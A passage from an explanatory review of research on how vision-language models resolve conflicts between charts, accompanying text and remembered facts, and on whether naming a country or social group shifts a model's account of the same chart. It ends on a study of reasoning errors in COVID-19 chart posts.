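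The researchers reported how much more often each model followed the image than the text. The table shows their figures for one dataset, ConflictQA, converted to the image's share of the answers that consistently followed one source or the other.

| Model | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 83% |
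| InternVL3-8B | 3% | 79% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 9% | 7% |

Swapping the order of the sources reversed which one the model preferred in eight of the 13 models on this dataset and in six on the other, NQ-Swap. Most of these models preferred whichever source came last. Deng and colleagues found the opposite in Phi3.5, which followed the text more when it came before the image. Models evidently don't share a general preference for the first or the last source.

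The models often followed the image, especially the commercial ones. This fits Barua and colleagues' rule, which allows a model to give images more weight. The effect of order is harder to reconcile with that rule. One could fit separate weights for each order, but each set would describe the model only in that layout. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which strongly favored the image elsewhere, gave it only a 52% to 60% share on NQ-Swap, where the two passages were nearly identical apart from the answer.

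Ghosh and colleagues put the chart first in some items and the report first in others, so order effects should roughly cancel out in their averages, but an ordinary user's prompt has only one order. If order affected a model's reading of charts the way it affected InternVL3-8B on these passages, placing the press release above or below the chart could determine which rate the model reported.

### Inside the model

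When a model gives the text's answer, it may still have registered what the image shows. The most relevant evidence on charts comes from *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026), in which three models judged scientific claims using a chart or a table. On the charts, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors for the image scored 84% to 89% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers that used only the wording of the claim peaked at 58% to 67%, so much of the information must have come from the chart.

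In all three models, a classifier working from the image vectors was more accurate than the model's own answers on every version of the charts, but not on the tables. The information in those vectors was also harder to recover at the last token, where the model forms its answer. InternVL3-8B attended to the image nearly as much as the image's share of the tokens would predict, but still failed to use the information in it.

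These charts were not paired with contradictory reports. But if the same loss occurs when a report contradicts the chart, the model could follow the report even when it had encoded the chart correctly, because the report's number reaches the answer more easily.

Experiments with other kinds of images also found that models had information they didn't use. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models pictures such as a blue banana. Some models answered "yellow", following memory instead of the image. Simple classifiers could recover the pictured colour from the models' early layers almost equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. How far the pictured colour led the remembered one in the last layer did predict the outcome. These pictures conflicted with memory, not with a written report, so the result only suggests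 what might happen with charts.

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested models on photographs paired with conflicting written descriptions. In LLaVA-NeXT, the text contributed more than the image to the output of the attention layers. When the researchers increased attention to whichever source contributed less, models reported the conflict more often, by up to 18 percentage points, so the imbalance is at least part of the reason models fail to report conflicts.

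The wording of a question can also direct a model to one source. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models either what the image showed or what the caption said. Models differed in which source they favoured. The researchers also found attention heads that promoted the answer from whichever source the question named. "What does the chart show for 2016?" might therefore get a different answer from "What was the rate in 2016?", though the experiment used no charts.

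The format of a question can also matter. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions about photographs in three formats. The model directed 19% of its attention to the relevant part of the image when the question was open, but only about 12% when it was yes/no and 13% when it was multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which may have made the models more likely to follow the text over the photographs. The questions in ChartQA-Conflict asked for a number without offering options, which may have made models more likely to follow the chart.

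## When does a model answer from memory instead of from the chart?

A title can change a model's answer just by naming the chart's subject. Suppose the unemployment chart covers a real country named in the title, and the 2016 bar shows 9%. The statistics office first published 11% and later revised it, but the model learned the old figure in training. Although the title and the chart are both correct, the country's name may lead the model to answer 11% from memory instead of reading the bar.

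### Charts that contradict well-known facts

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, tested models on charts that contradict well-known facts. In their main example, a bubble chart of the planets swaps the sizes of Mars and Jupiter, and the model is asked, "Which planet has the larger diameter?" The answer is Mars according to the chart but Jupiter according to general knowledge.

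The test, CVLAT, has 48 multiple-choice questions adapted from a standard test of how well people read charts. The options include the chart's answer, the real-world answer and "omit". Someone who relied on real-world facts instead of the chart could not answer most of the questions correctly. Fifteen models answered each question 120 times in June 2026, with the options in different orders and reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

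A model that chooses Jupiter may prefer its memory, or it may simply be unable to read the chart. The researchers therefore added two controls. One showed the same charts with neutral placeholders instead of names, and the other asked the questions without any chart. Their visual-factual reliance index (VFRI) compares the model's choices with what it could do in these controls. For each question,

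$$\text{VFRI} = \frac{r_V - r_F}{r_V + r_F}, \qquad r_V = \frac{V}{V_{\text{anon}}}, \qquad r_F = \frac{F}{F_Q}$$

Here $V$ is how often the model chooses the chart's answer, and $F$ is how often it chooses the real-world answer. $V_{\text{anon}}$ is how often it reads the chart correctly without the names, and $F_Q$ is how often it gives the correct fact without the chart. All four are corrected for guessing. The index is averaged over the questions and runs from −1 (always memory) to 1 (always the chart).

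Suppose a model chooses Mars 40% of the time and Jupiter 50%. If it correctly reads the chart without names 80% of the time and always identifies Jupiter as larger from memory, both ratios are 0.5 and the index is 0.

The table shows eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Chart's answer, names hidden | Chart's answer, names shown | Real-world answer, names shown | VFRI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
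| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 91% | 6% | 0.89 (0.77 to 0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 79% | 14% | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.87) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 64% | 31% | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.56) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 49% | 38% | 0.25 (−0.01 to 0.50) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 33% | 47% | 0.05 (−0.27 to 0.36) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 33% | 54% | −0.11 (−0.37 to 0.15) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 38% | 51% | −0.50 (−0.72 to −0.25) |
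| Grok 4.20 | 36% | 17% | 58% | −0.59 (−0.78 to −0.37) |

Of the 15 models, nine had a positive index, meaning they leaned towards the chart, and the other six leaned towards memory. The interval includes zero for six of the 15, so four models clearly followed the chart and five clearly followed memory.

Qwen3-VL-8B is one of the nine even though it chose the real-world answer more often than the chart's. Its index is positive because the index adjusts for how poorly the model reads charts even without names. This adjustment makes sense for measuring a preference, but the raw percentages are more useful to someone who needs the chart's value.

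The first two columns compare answers on the same charts with and without names. All 15 models chose the chart's answer less often when they could see what the chart was about. The drop ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 39 for Llama 4 Maverick. So ordinary labels can change how a model reads a chart, even when they make no claim about the data. Real charts rarely contradict common knowledge this flatly, so these drops don't show how large the effect is in everyday use.

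As with false captions, the models that read charts best were the hardest to mislead. But reading ability doesn't explain all of the difference, because Qwen3-VL-32B read the charts without names about as well as GPT-5.5 and still answered from memory much more often. It also didn't know more facts than the other two Qwen models, since all three got about 63% of the questions right without a chart. The models must also differ in how much weight they give to what they remember. Telling them which source to trust changed that weight in some models but not in others.

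### What people do with the same charts

Thirty people in the United States answered the same 48 questions without being told that the data were false. They chose the chart's answer 61% of the time and the real-world answer 13% of the time. All 30 had a positive index, averaging 0.64 and ranging from 0.12 to 0.94. These scores leave out the two controls, so they aren't strictly comparable with the models' scores.

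The participants knew that the questions were about interpreting visualizations, and the prompt described the models as assistants for analysing visualizations. But the question "Which planet has the larger diameter?" doesn't mention the chart, and "Jupiter" is correct for the real planets. CVLAT therefore shows whether a model uses the chart or its memory when the question doesn't specify which, and an answer from memory isn't always a mistake.

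GPT-5.5 scored 80% on the original test, where most charts match reality and memory can help, but 66% on a version with randomized data. When it had to describe the chart and list the relevant values before answering, it scored 94% on the original and 88% on the randomized version. The gap shrank from 14 points to 6, which suggests that working through the values makes a model rely less on memory, although randomized data may also make some charts harder to read.

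### Published charts with new data

In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the data in published charts and kept the questions the same. They took 440 questions from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum and had GPT-5.2 turn the charts into code. They redrew each chart once with its original data and ten times with new data, and a program calculated the new answers.

In May 2026, nine commercial models averaged 57% on the ChartMuseum charts, both as published and when redrawn with the original data. When the charts were redrawn with new data, the models averaged 45%, so the redrawing itself didn't cause the drop. On ChartQA, accuracy fell by only 3 points, and on CharXiv it rose slightly.

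The researchers then looked only at charts where a model had answered the published version correctly. They sorted its answers to the new versions into three groups:

- A correct update is the right answer for the new data.
- A stale prediction is the same answer as for the published chart, although it is now wrong.
- A noisy update is a different answer that is also wrong.

Suppose we ask a model which year had the lowest rate in the unemployment chart. The correct answer is 2016 for the original chart and 2020 for a new version. When the model sees the new version, "2020" is a correct update, "2016" is a stale prediction, and "2010", which matches neither chart, is a noisy update. The model sees each chart in a separate request, so it can't copy its earlier answer.

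The table gives each model's rates in per cent. The last column shows stale predictions on CharXiv, and the others are for ChartMuseum.

| Model | Correct update | Noisy update | Stale prediction | Stale, CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 28.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.4 | 27.5 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0 | 27.8 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 27.9 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
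| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.4 | 35.5 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.3 | 33.9 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3 | 37.2 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.3 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.0 | 39.3 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 41.8 | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.2 | 47.4 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36.3 | 50.9 | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.5 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 23.0 |
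| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.8 | 38.1 | 27.0 | 18.9 |

On ChartQA, stale predictions made up less than 1% of every commercial model's answers and at most 4% of any open model's.

Noisy updates were more common than stale predictions for every model, so most failures don't look like answers from memory. In one case, the new data moved the peak of a metals price index from May to December 2024. The axis had no label for December, and when asked when the index peaked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered November, the nearest label.

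The stale rate can also understate how often models answer from memory. In some new versions the correct answer stays the same, so a model that remembered it would get credit for a correct update.

### Did the model remember the answer or miss the change?

A stale prediction has two plausible explanations. The model may have memorized the published chart or its answer, since all three benchmarks are public, or it may have looked at the new chart and missed what changed because the layout is so similar to the original.

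One ChartMuseum chart shows the ages at which people take part in various activities, and the question asks which "time waster" lasts longest. In the published chart, the answer is watching TV. In the version with new data, another activity lasts longest, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still answered watching TV. GPT-5.4 justified its answers for the two versions in almost the same words.

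To see whether this was typical, Jiang and colleagues had another model rate, from 0 to 100, how much the explanation for a new chart reused specific claims from the explanation for the published one. GPT-5.4's explanations averaged 89 for stale predictions and 59 for noisy updates, and the other two models showed similar gaps. This is weak evidence of memorization, because two explanations for the same answer will resemble each other whatever the cause, while the explanation for a noisy update has to justify a different answer.

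Other results fit the idea that models missed the change. After answering correctly on the published chart, the commercial models got 79% of new versions right when the answer was in the chart's text, but only 46% when they had to judge the marks. A printed number is easier to notice than a slightly longer bar, although it might also be more likely to override a memory. Chance plays a part too. When five GPT models repeated the ChartMuseum test twice, they failed again in both runs on only 67% of the charts where they had originally failed to generalize.

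The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations, but further tests could:

1. Ask the question without the chart. If the model gives the published answer anyway, it has probably memorized it or can guess it from the question.
2. Hide the names, as CVLAT does. Stale predictions should become rarer if the names trigger a memory, but not if the model overlooks a change in the marks.
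3. Make the change larger. A model that overlooks small changes should notice a big one, while a memorized answer may persist.
4. Compare the new versions with each other. No model could have memorized these, so they show how often an answer carries over just because two charts look alike.

### The same effect outside charts

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, found a much stronger effect with altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes or a puma with five legs. Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones, where 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

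Printing the subject's name on the altered picture, much like a title, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, even though the models already recognized the subjects without it. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, probably because it removed other cues to the familiar subject. A simple classifier could recover the number of legs from the vision encoders' vectors 95% of the time, so the encoders didn't cause the errors on animals.

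How often a model answers from memory also depends on the kind of picture. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the answer that prior knowledge suggested for 85% of altered counting images but only 15% of altered industrial images.

### How memory overrides an image

In some experiments, models make the opposite mistake and follow the image when the question asks for general knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five small open models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models were usually right when asked the colour of the strawberry in the picture, but when asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they were right only 18% to 56% of the time and often said "blue".

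The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that made it answer from memory. They found that these were less than 5% of the attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Switching these heads off changed 68% to 96% of the answers from memory, but at most 7.5% of the answers from the image. In these models, the image therefore determines the answer by default, and memory overrides it only through a specific mechanism. A smaller test with other odd pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, showed the same pattern with weaker effects.

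This doesn't necessarily contradict the results with altered logos, because a fourth stripe is a smaller visual change than a strawberry that is blue all over. Barua and colleagues' rule that models add up evidence from different sources would predict that models answer from memory more often when the visual evidence is weak. A bar slightly taller than expected is probably more like the extra stripe than the blue strawberry, but nobody has traced these attention heads on charts.

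Memory can also override text that comes with an image. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a typed statement that contradicted a known fact, then asked about its subject. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered with the artist it remembered in 4% of cases when the question named a painting, and in 52% when the question showed the painting instead. The researchers argue that the model takes more layers to recognize a picture than a name, so the statement takes effect too late to suppress the memory. The gap was small in Gemma 3 27B and for some kinds of fact. If charts work the same way, a typed note that the figures have been revised may not always stop a model from recalling the old ones.

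### When memory is useful

Readers can use prior knowledge to catch errors that the chart alone doesn't reveal. If a designer swaps the labels for Mars and Jupiter, only a reader who knows something about planets will notice. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that favour memory may be safer where misleading charts are likely, though they didn't test this.

A model's memory can be wrong. In CVLAT's control without charts, the 15 models got between 58% and 89% of the facts right, even though the facts were chosen because they are widely known. A chart can also differ from memory for good reasons, such as showing a forecast, a revised figure or a different definition of unemployment.

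When a chart contradicts a well-known fact, the best reply gives both the chart's version and the fact, as it would if a chart and a report disagreed: "The chart shows Mars as larger than Jupiter, but Jupiter is actually much larger, so the labels may be swapped." Answering only "Mars" repeats the misprint, while answering only "Jupiter" may lead the user to believe that the chart shows this and never discover the error.

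## Does naming a country or a social group change the account of the same chart?

A name can draw a model's answer towards what it learned in training, as the chart of Mars and Jupiter showed. It can also affect how the model judges data that it reads correctly. Suppose the unemployment chart has no country label, and one user says it shows Switzerland while another says it shows South Sudan. If the model describes a recovery to the first user and a crisis to the second, it has produced a narrative shift, meaning that its account of the same chart changes because the request names a different country or group.

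### One hundred charts and sixty countries

In *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested whether naming a different country changes a model's account of the same chart. They took 100 charts from VisText, each about a single country, and removed the country's name from the titles and axes. Equal numbers of charts showed improving, worsening, stable and fluctuating trends. In their requests to the model, they then attributed every chart to each of 60 countries in turn, 20 each from the high-, middle- and low-income groups.

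Six small or inexpensive models from 2024 each wrote 6,000 responses. They were prompted to give a summary and a clearly positive or negative opinion in exactly five sentences. A judge model, either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated each opinion from 1 (most negative) to 10 (most positive).

One chart showed a poverty rate that fluctuated between 1990 and 2015 and ended lower than it began. When the request named Switzerland, GPT-4o mini credited "effective policies and improved living conditions", and the judge gave the opinion a 10. When it named South Sudan, the model wrote of "persistent economic instability", and the judge gave that opinion a 2. Both responses mentioned the fluctuations and the fall, so the model didn't misread the line in either case, but it based its positive opinion on the fall and its negative one on the fluctuations.

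The 60 countries form 1,770 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the ratings of the same 100 charts with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one country's ratings tend to be higher than the other's. They used the same test to compare the income groups.

| Model | Country pairs with a significant difference | High against low income (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | below 0.001 |
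| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.5% | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 28.2% | below 0.001 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 26.5% | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.6% | 0.49 |

With the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly by chance, and every model was well above that. But each country belongs to 59 pairs, so one country with unusually low ratings can produce dozens of significant pairs. The percentages also include pairs of two rich or two poor countries. The comparison of income groups is therefore better evidence that models favour rich countries. Four models gave high-income countries better ratings than low-income ones, and the other two showed no significant difference.

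Although the models ran at temperature 1.0, run-to-run variation is unlikely to have caused this result because it tends to cancel out over 2,000 ratings per income group, as it does in the Deception Score.

It's harder to say how large the favouritism is. The comparison of income groups gives p-values but no average gap in ratings, and with 2,000 ratings per group even a small gap can be statistically significant. The published test statistics also contradict the p-values. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the table gives a p-value of 0.72, which is no evidence of a difference, but the z-value of −26.7 beside it should produce a p-value close to zero.

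The judge could have been biased too, because it saw the country names. Three people rated 150 of the responses, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.97, but the raters also saw the names. Mahbub and colleagues answer that favourable accounts of poor countries still got high ratings. One account of Afghanistan's population growth got a 9, so the judge was evidently reacting to more than the name.

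For GPT-4o mini, the evidence of a gap between rich and poor countries was weakest for worsening trends (p = 0.005) and far stronger for the other three kinds of trend. A clearly bad trend probably gets a low rating whichever country the request names, so the name has less effect. The type of chart (line, bar or area) made little difference.

### How much can one striking pair show?

Gemini 1.5 Flash called a chart of youth unemployment, which showed small fluctuations and an overall decline, a "positive trend" for Australia and "alarming" for South Sudan. It was one of two models in the study with no significant difference between rich and poor countries, but Mahbub and colleagues argue that such examples show it is still biased in certain cases.

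A single pair of responses is weak evidence of how biased a model is, because the request forces the model to take a side. Suppose the model gives a positive opinion in 55% of runs for Switzerland and 45% for South Sudan, and the judge rates positive opinions 9 and negative ones 2. The average ratings would differ by only 0.7 points. But in about 30% of pairs (0.55 × 0.55), Switzerland would get a 9 and South Sudan a 2, and in about 20% (0.45 × 0.45) the ratings would be reversed. Anyone who saw only pairs from the first group would conclude that the model was extremely biased.

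The researchers picked their examples from charts where the ratings diverged strongly, and GPT-4o mini's average ratings differed most between Switzerland and South Sudan. The examples show what a shift looks like, but the evidence that one exists comes from the tests on thousands of ratings.

Mahbub and colleagues argue that forcing the model to give an opinion is realistic because users often ask follow-up questions until even a cautious model takes a stance. That may be true of some conversations, but the study didn't test plain summaries for comparison.

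### Six social attributes

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues extended the method from countries to social groups with a benchmark called ChartBias. They started with 17,415 charts from VisText, the OECD, Statista and the Pew Research Center. Two of the researchers independently checked each chart, cropped titles that named a group, and kept only the charts they agreed on. This left 820, mostly line charts.

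The benchmark covers six attributes with two groups each: race (White or Black), income (low or high), age (young or old), gender (male or female), religion (Christian or Muslim) and immigration status (citizen or immigrant). Each attribute is paired only with the charts it suits, such as 606 charts for age and 809 for religion, which gives 4,319 pairs across all six attributes. The researchers tested 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

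The first of the three measures is narrative shift. The model is told that the chart "is about" one of the two groups and a topic, and is asked for a five-sentence account with a strong opinion. This is repeated for the other group, and the score is the cosine distance between the two accounts with the group names masked.

GPT-4o described the same chart of youth unemployment differently depending on the group named. It called the decline after 2007 a "substantial improvement" for White youth but described a "lack of meaningful progress" for Black youth. Another chart showed the number of internet users rising and then dipping at the end. GPT-4o called the dip "minor" for high-income people but wrote that it "tempers the momentum" for low-income people.

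The table gives the average distance for eight of the models.

| Model | Race | Income | Age | Gender | Religion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
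| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Claude 4 Sonnet wrote almost the same account for White and Black people, with only 9% of pairs more than 0.10 apart, compared with 87% for Christians and Muslims. The paper doesn't explain the contrast. Claude's training may have discouraged different treatment by race more than by religion, but the distance can't confirm that. The distance would also be large if Claude had reasonably objected, for one group but not the other, that the chart contains nothing about religion.

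Of the 72 combinations of a model and an attribute, eight passed the researchers' equivalence test, which used a margin of 0.10. Three were for age, three for gender, one for race and one for income, the last two both with Claude. No model passed for religion or immigration status.

The distance between two accounts measures how much they differ, but only the accounts themselves show which group fared worse. The printed examples mostly favour the more privileged group, but the researchers read only 48 pairs for their qualitative analysis. Masking removes only the group names, so if an account of old people mentions pensions and one of young people mentions first jobs, the distance grows even if both are equally hopeful.

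### How much of the distance is noise?

ChartBias collected 155,484 responses, which is exactly 12 models times 12,957 requests (8,638 accounts and 4,319 group choices), so each request ran once per model. It therefore has no repeated requests to serve as a control, and some of the difference between two accounts must be run-to-run variation.

The researchers' inspection of 200 pairs supports using the 0.10 threshold as a sign that two accounts differ in a way that matters to readers. The inspection doesn't show that the group name caused the difference, because a model told to take a strong stance could also change its verdict when given the same request twice.

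A model's lowest average distance in the table is a rough upper limit on its run-to-run variation. If a name has no effect, the average distance equals that variation, and a name can increase the distance but is unlikely to reduce it. This assumes that the variation is similar for all six attributes, which is plausible because the requests differ only in the group and most charts appear under every attribute.

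For Claude 4 Sonnet the limit is 0.02, so nearly all of its 0.25 for religion must come from the names. Swapping "White" for "Black" also changes the wording, so a general sensitivity to any changed word can't explain the 0.25 either. For Gemini 3 Flash the limit is 0.08, which leaves at least 0.14 of its 0.22 for religion. The same calculation is much less informative for the two GPT models. GPT-4o's averages run from 0.14 to 0.18 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.22, so the names need to account for only 0.04 in each model. They may account for far more, but confirming that would require a repeat control.

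Earlier work on text-only models is a reason to insist on such controls. Yang and colleagues re-examined MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that models' treatment decisions change with a patient's gender and with writing style. When these effects were compared with those of harmless edits, only 5 of 120 statistical tests were still significant. In a second re-examination, of racial differences in advice on pain treatment, harmless edits also produced counterparts to four of the five significant effects.

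Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a better design for long answers in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*. They collect several answers for each group and test whether answers for different groups differ more than answers for the same group. They also compare individual claims, because a similarity score for whole texts can miss one claim that differs. Applying this design to ChartBias would separate the effect of the name from random variation between answers.

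### Guessing whom the chart describes

The second measure, which Rahman and colleagues call group hallucination, is how often a model attributes a chart to a group without evidence. The model first writes four factual sentences about the chart without mentioning any group. The researchers then give it those sentences and the topic, and ask which of two groups the chart "more likely" represents. Nothing in the chart points to either group, so they count only abstention as correct.

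Most models chose a group nearly every time. GPT-4o picked White for 72% of the charts, Christian for 76% and citizen for 79%. Claude 4 Sonnet split almost evenly on race and income, at 51% White and 52% low-income, but it still failed under this measure because it never abstained on either attribute. The smallest Qwen model leaned the opposite way from GPT-4o, picking Black for 93% of the charts and high-income for 90%.

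These rates are weak evidence of prejudice. The printed prompt leaves out the option to abstain and gives "A" as its sample answer, which might nudge a model towards the first group. A model could also be guessing from population shares. In the United States, White people outnumber Black people, Christians outnumber Muslims, and citizens outnumber immigrants. A person forced to guess whom an unlabelled chart describes would also pick the larger group, without necessarily thinking badly of the smaller one.

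One model, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, which was among the weakest, did abstain on 97% of the gender questions and 77% of the age questions, but it always named a group for religion and immigration status. If it had abstained for the right reason, it would have done so for those attributes too. It may instead have written answers that fitted neither option.

The second request also tells the model to decide only from the written sentences. So this measure captures which groups a model associates with a topic and a description, and the bars and lines affect the result only through what the model wrote about them.

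### Good trends and bad trends

The third measure, preference polarity, is more informative. The researchers labelled each chart positive, neutral or negative according to its trend, then checked whether a model's choice of group changed with the label. Population shares can't explain such a change, because White people are in the majority whether a line is rising or falling.

The table shows how often eight models chose White over Black, and low-income over high-income.

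| Model | White, positive charts | White, negative charts | Low-income, positive charts | Low-income, negative charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 50.3% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 58.6% | 56.3% | 87.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7% | 58.2% | 77.4% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 72.6% | 54.1% | 65.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 92.0% | 79.3% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
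| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.8% | 37.9% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.1% | 51.4% | 51.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o chose White 35 percentage points more often for positive charts than for negative ones (95% confidence interval about 26 to 43 points, based on 287 positive and 177 negative charts). Run-to-run variation can't explain this gap, since it would affect positive and negative charts alike. GPT-5's 4-point difference for race could easily be due to chance, but its 31-point difference for income is too large for that.

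Eleven of the 12 models chose White more often for positive charts than for negative ones, although the difference was above 10 points in only five. The results for income were less consistent, with eight models choosing low-income more often for negative charts and four choosing it more often for positive ones. Gemini 3 Flash showed the largest difference of all, choosing low-income for 77% of the positive charts and 40% of the negative ones. The models also differed in which immigration-status group they chose more often for positive charts.

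For Qwen3-VL-8B on income, the paper's text gives a fall from 63.92% on positive charts to 27.27% on negative ones, but its table gives 30.00% for the positive charts. The table is almost certainly right, because weighting its three rates by the number of charts in each class gives 29.2%, exactly the overall rate that the paper reports elsewhere. With 63.92%, the overall rate would be about 43%. So this model's choice hardly changed with the trend.

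However, the positive and negative charts are different charts and may cover different subjects. In the paper's examples, the positive chart shows pay per employee and the negative one shows deaths. If more of the negative charts are about poverty, a model could choose low-income because of the subject rather than the trend. Subject can't fully explain the results, because Gemini 3 Flash was given the same charts as GPT-4o and its choices shifted in the opposite direction. But it could account for part of the change in any one model.

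A tester could remove the problem by mirroring each chart's data so that a rise becomes a fall, keeping the subject and labels the same, and asking about both versions. If GPT-4o still chose White more often for the version with the good trend, only the trend could be the reason.

### When the name adds real context

A name carries information that can justify a different account of the same chart, so both studies are too strict in assuming that the account should stay the same when the name changes. A growing population, for example, can strain a country with few schools and hospitals more than a rich one. GPT-4o mini's responses made roughly this point, describing a chart of population growth as good news for France (rated 10) and bad news for Afghanistan (rated 3). The gap between the ratings may seem too large, but the two countries' circumstances do differ.

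The two verdicts on the poverty chart are much harder to defend. A country's circumstances might explain why poverty fell, or raise doubts about the figures, but they don't make a fall in poverty a bad result. Mahbub and colleagues similarly accept that the meaning of a trend in birth rates can depend on a country's economy, but cite poverty and investment as subjects where it is widely understood which direction is good.

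Real-world context can even support the opposite of the model's account. In the United States, unemployment has long been higher among Black youth than among White youth. If the chart that GPT-4o described shows American figures, any given rate on it is better by past standards for Black youth than for White youth. Yet GPT-4o called the rate "high" for Black youth and described it more favourably for White youth.

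Swapping names also creates false charts. The population chart reaches about 40 million people in 2025, and GPT-4o mini reported this for France without comment, although France has well over 60 million. The best response would have pointed out that the figures can't be France's. A model that flagged this for France but not for Afghanistan would look biased in a test that rewards identical accounts.

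A user can reasonably expect the model to keep its outside knowledge separate from what the chart shows. "Poverty fell, but South Sudan's civil war began in 2013, so the latest figures may be unreliable" gives a reason the user can check. The response about "persistent economic instability" gave no such fact and presented the instability as something the line showed.

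## Can a model notice that a caption misstates its chart?

A caption can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. For example, the caption "Youth unemployment rose after the 2016 reform, so the reform failed" describes the rise in the unemployment chart correctly, but the chart's three bars can't show what caused it. A model that only checked the caption's figures against the bars would miss this error.

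Captions that misstate their charts are common. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) examined 9,958 Twitter posts from 2020 and 2021 that contained charts about COVID-19. Most just reported data, but 1,539 used the chart to argue a point, for example against lockdowns or in favour of vaccines. Of these, 1,291 (84%) contained a reasoning error. More than half of the charts in the 1,539 posts were screenshots from reputable sources, such as government dashboards.

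The researchers called a post misleading if its text contained a reasoning error. Chart flaws such as a truncated axis or a second y-axis were no more common in these posts (about 11%) than in the others (13%). The researchers had also asked four people to rate how deceptive 400 of the posts were, but the raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.24.

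### Seven reasoning errors

The table shows how many of the 1,291 misleading posts contained each error. A post can contain several.

| Error | Share of posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim from correlation | 54% | Cases in Uruguay rose after vaccination began, so the vaccine caused the rise. |
| Cherry-picking | 45% | US cases were higher in summer 2021 than in summer 2020, so vaccination failed. (The post left out a large fall in between.) |
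| Arbitrary threshold | 35% | "Only" 1 in 23 UK deaths was from COVID-19, so the disease isn't a serious problem. |
| Data validity | 11% | Flu cases dropped to zero, so officials must be counting flu as COVID-19. |
| Ignoring statistical nuance | 8% | Most people infected in a Massachusetts outbreak were vaccinated, so the vaccinated spread the disease. (Most residents were vaccinated.) |
| Misrepresenting studies | 2% | A drug worked in a laboratory dish, so it works in patients. |
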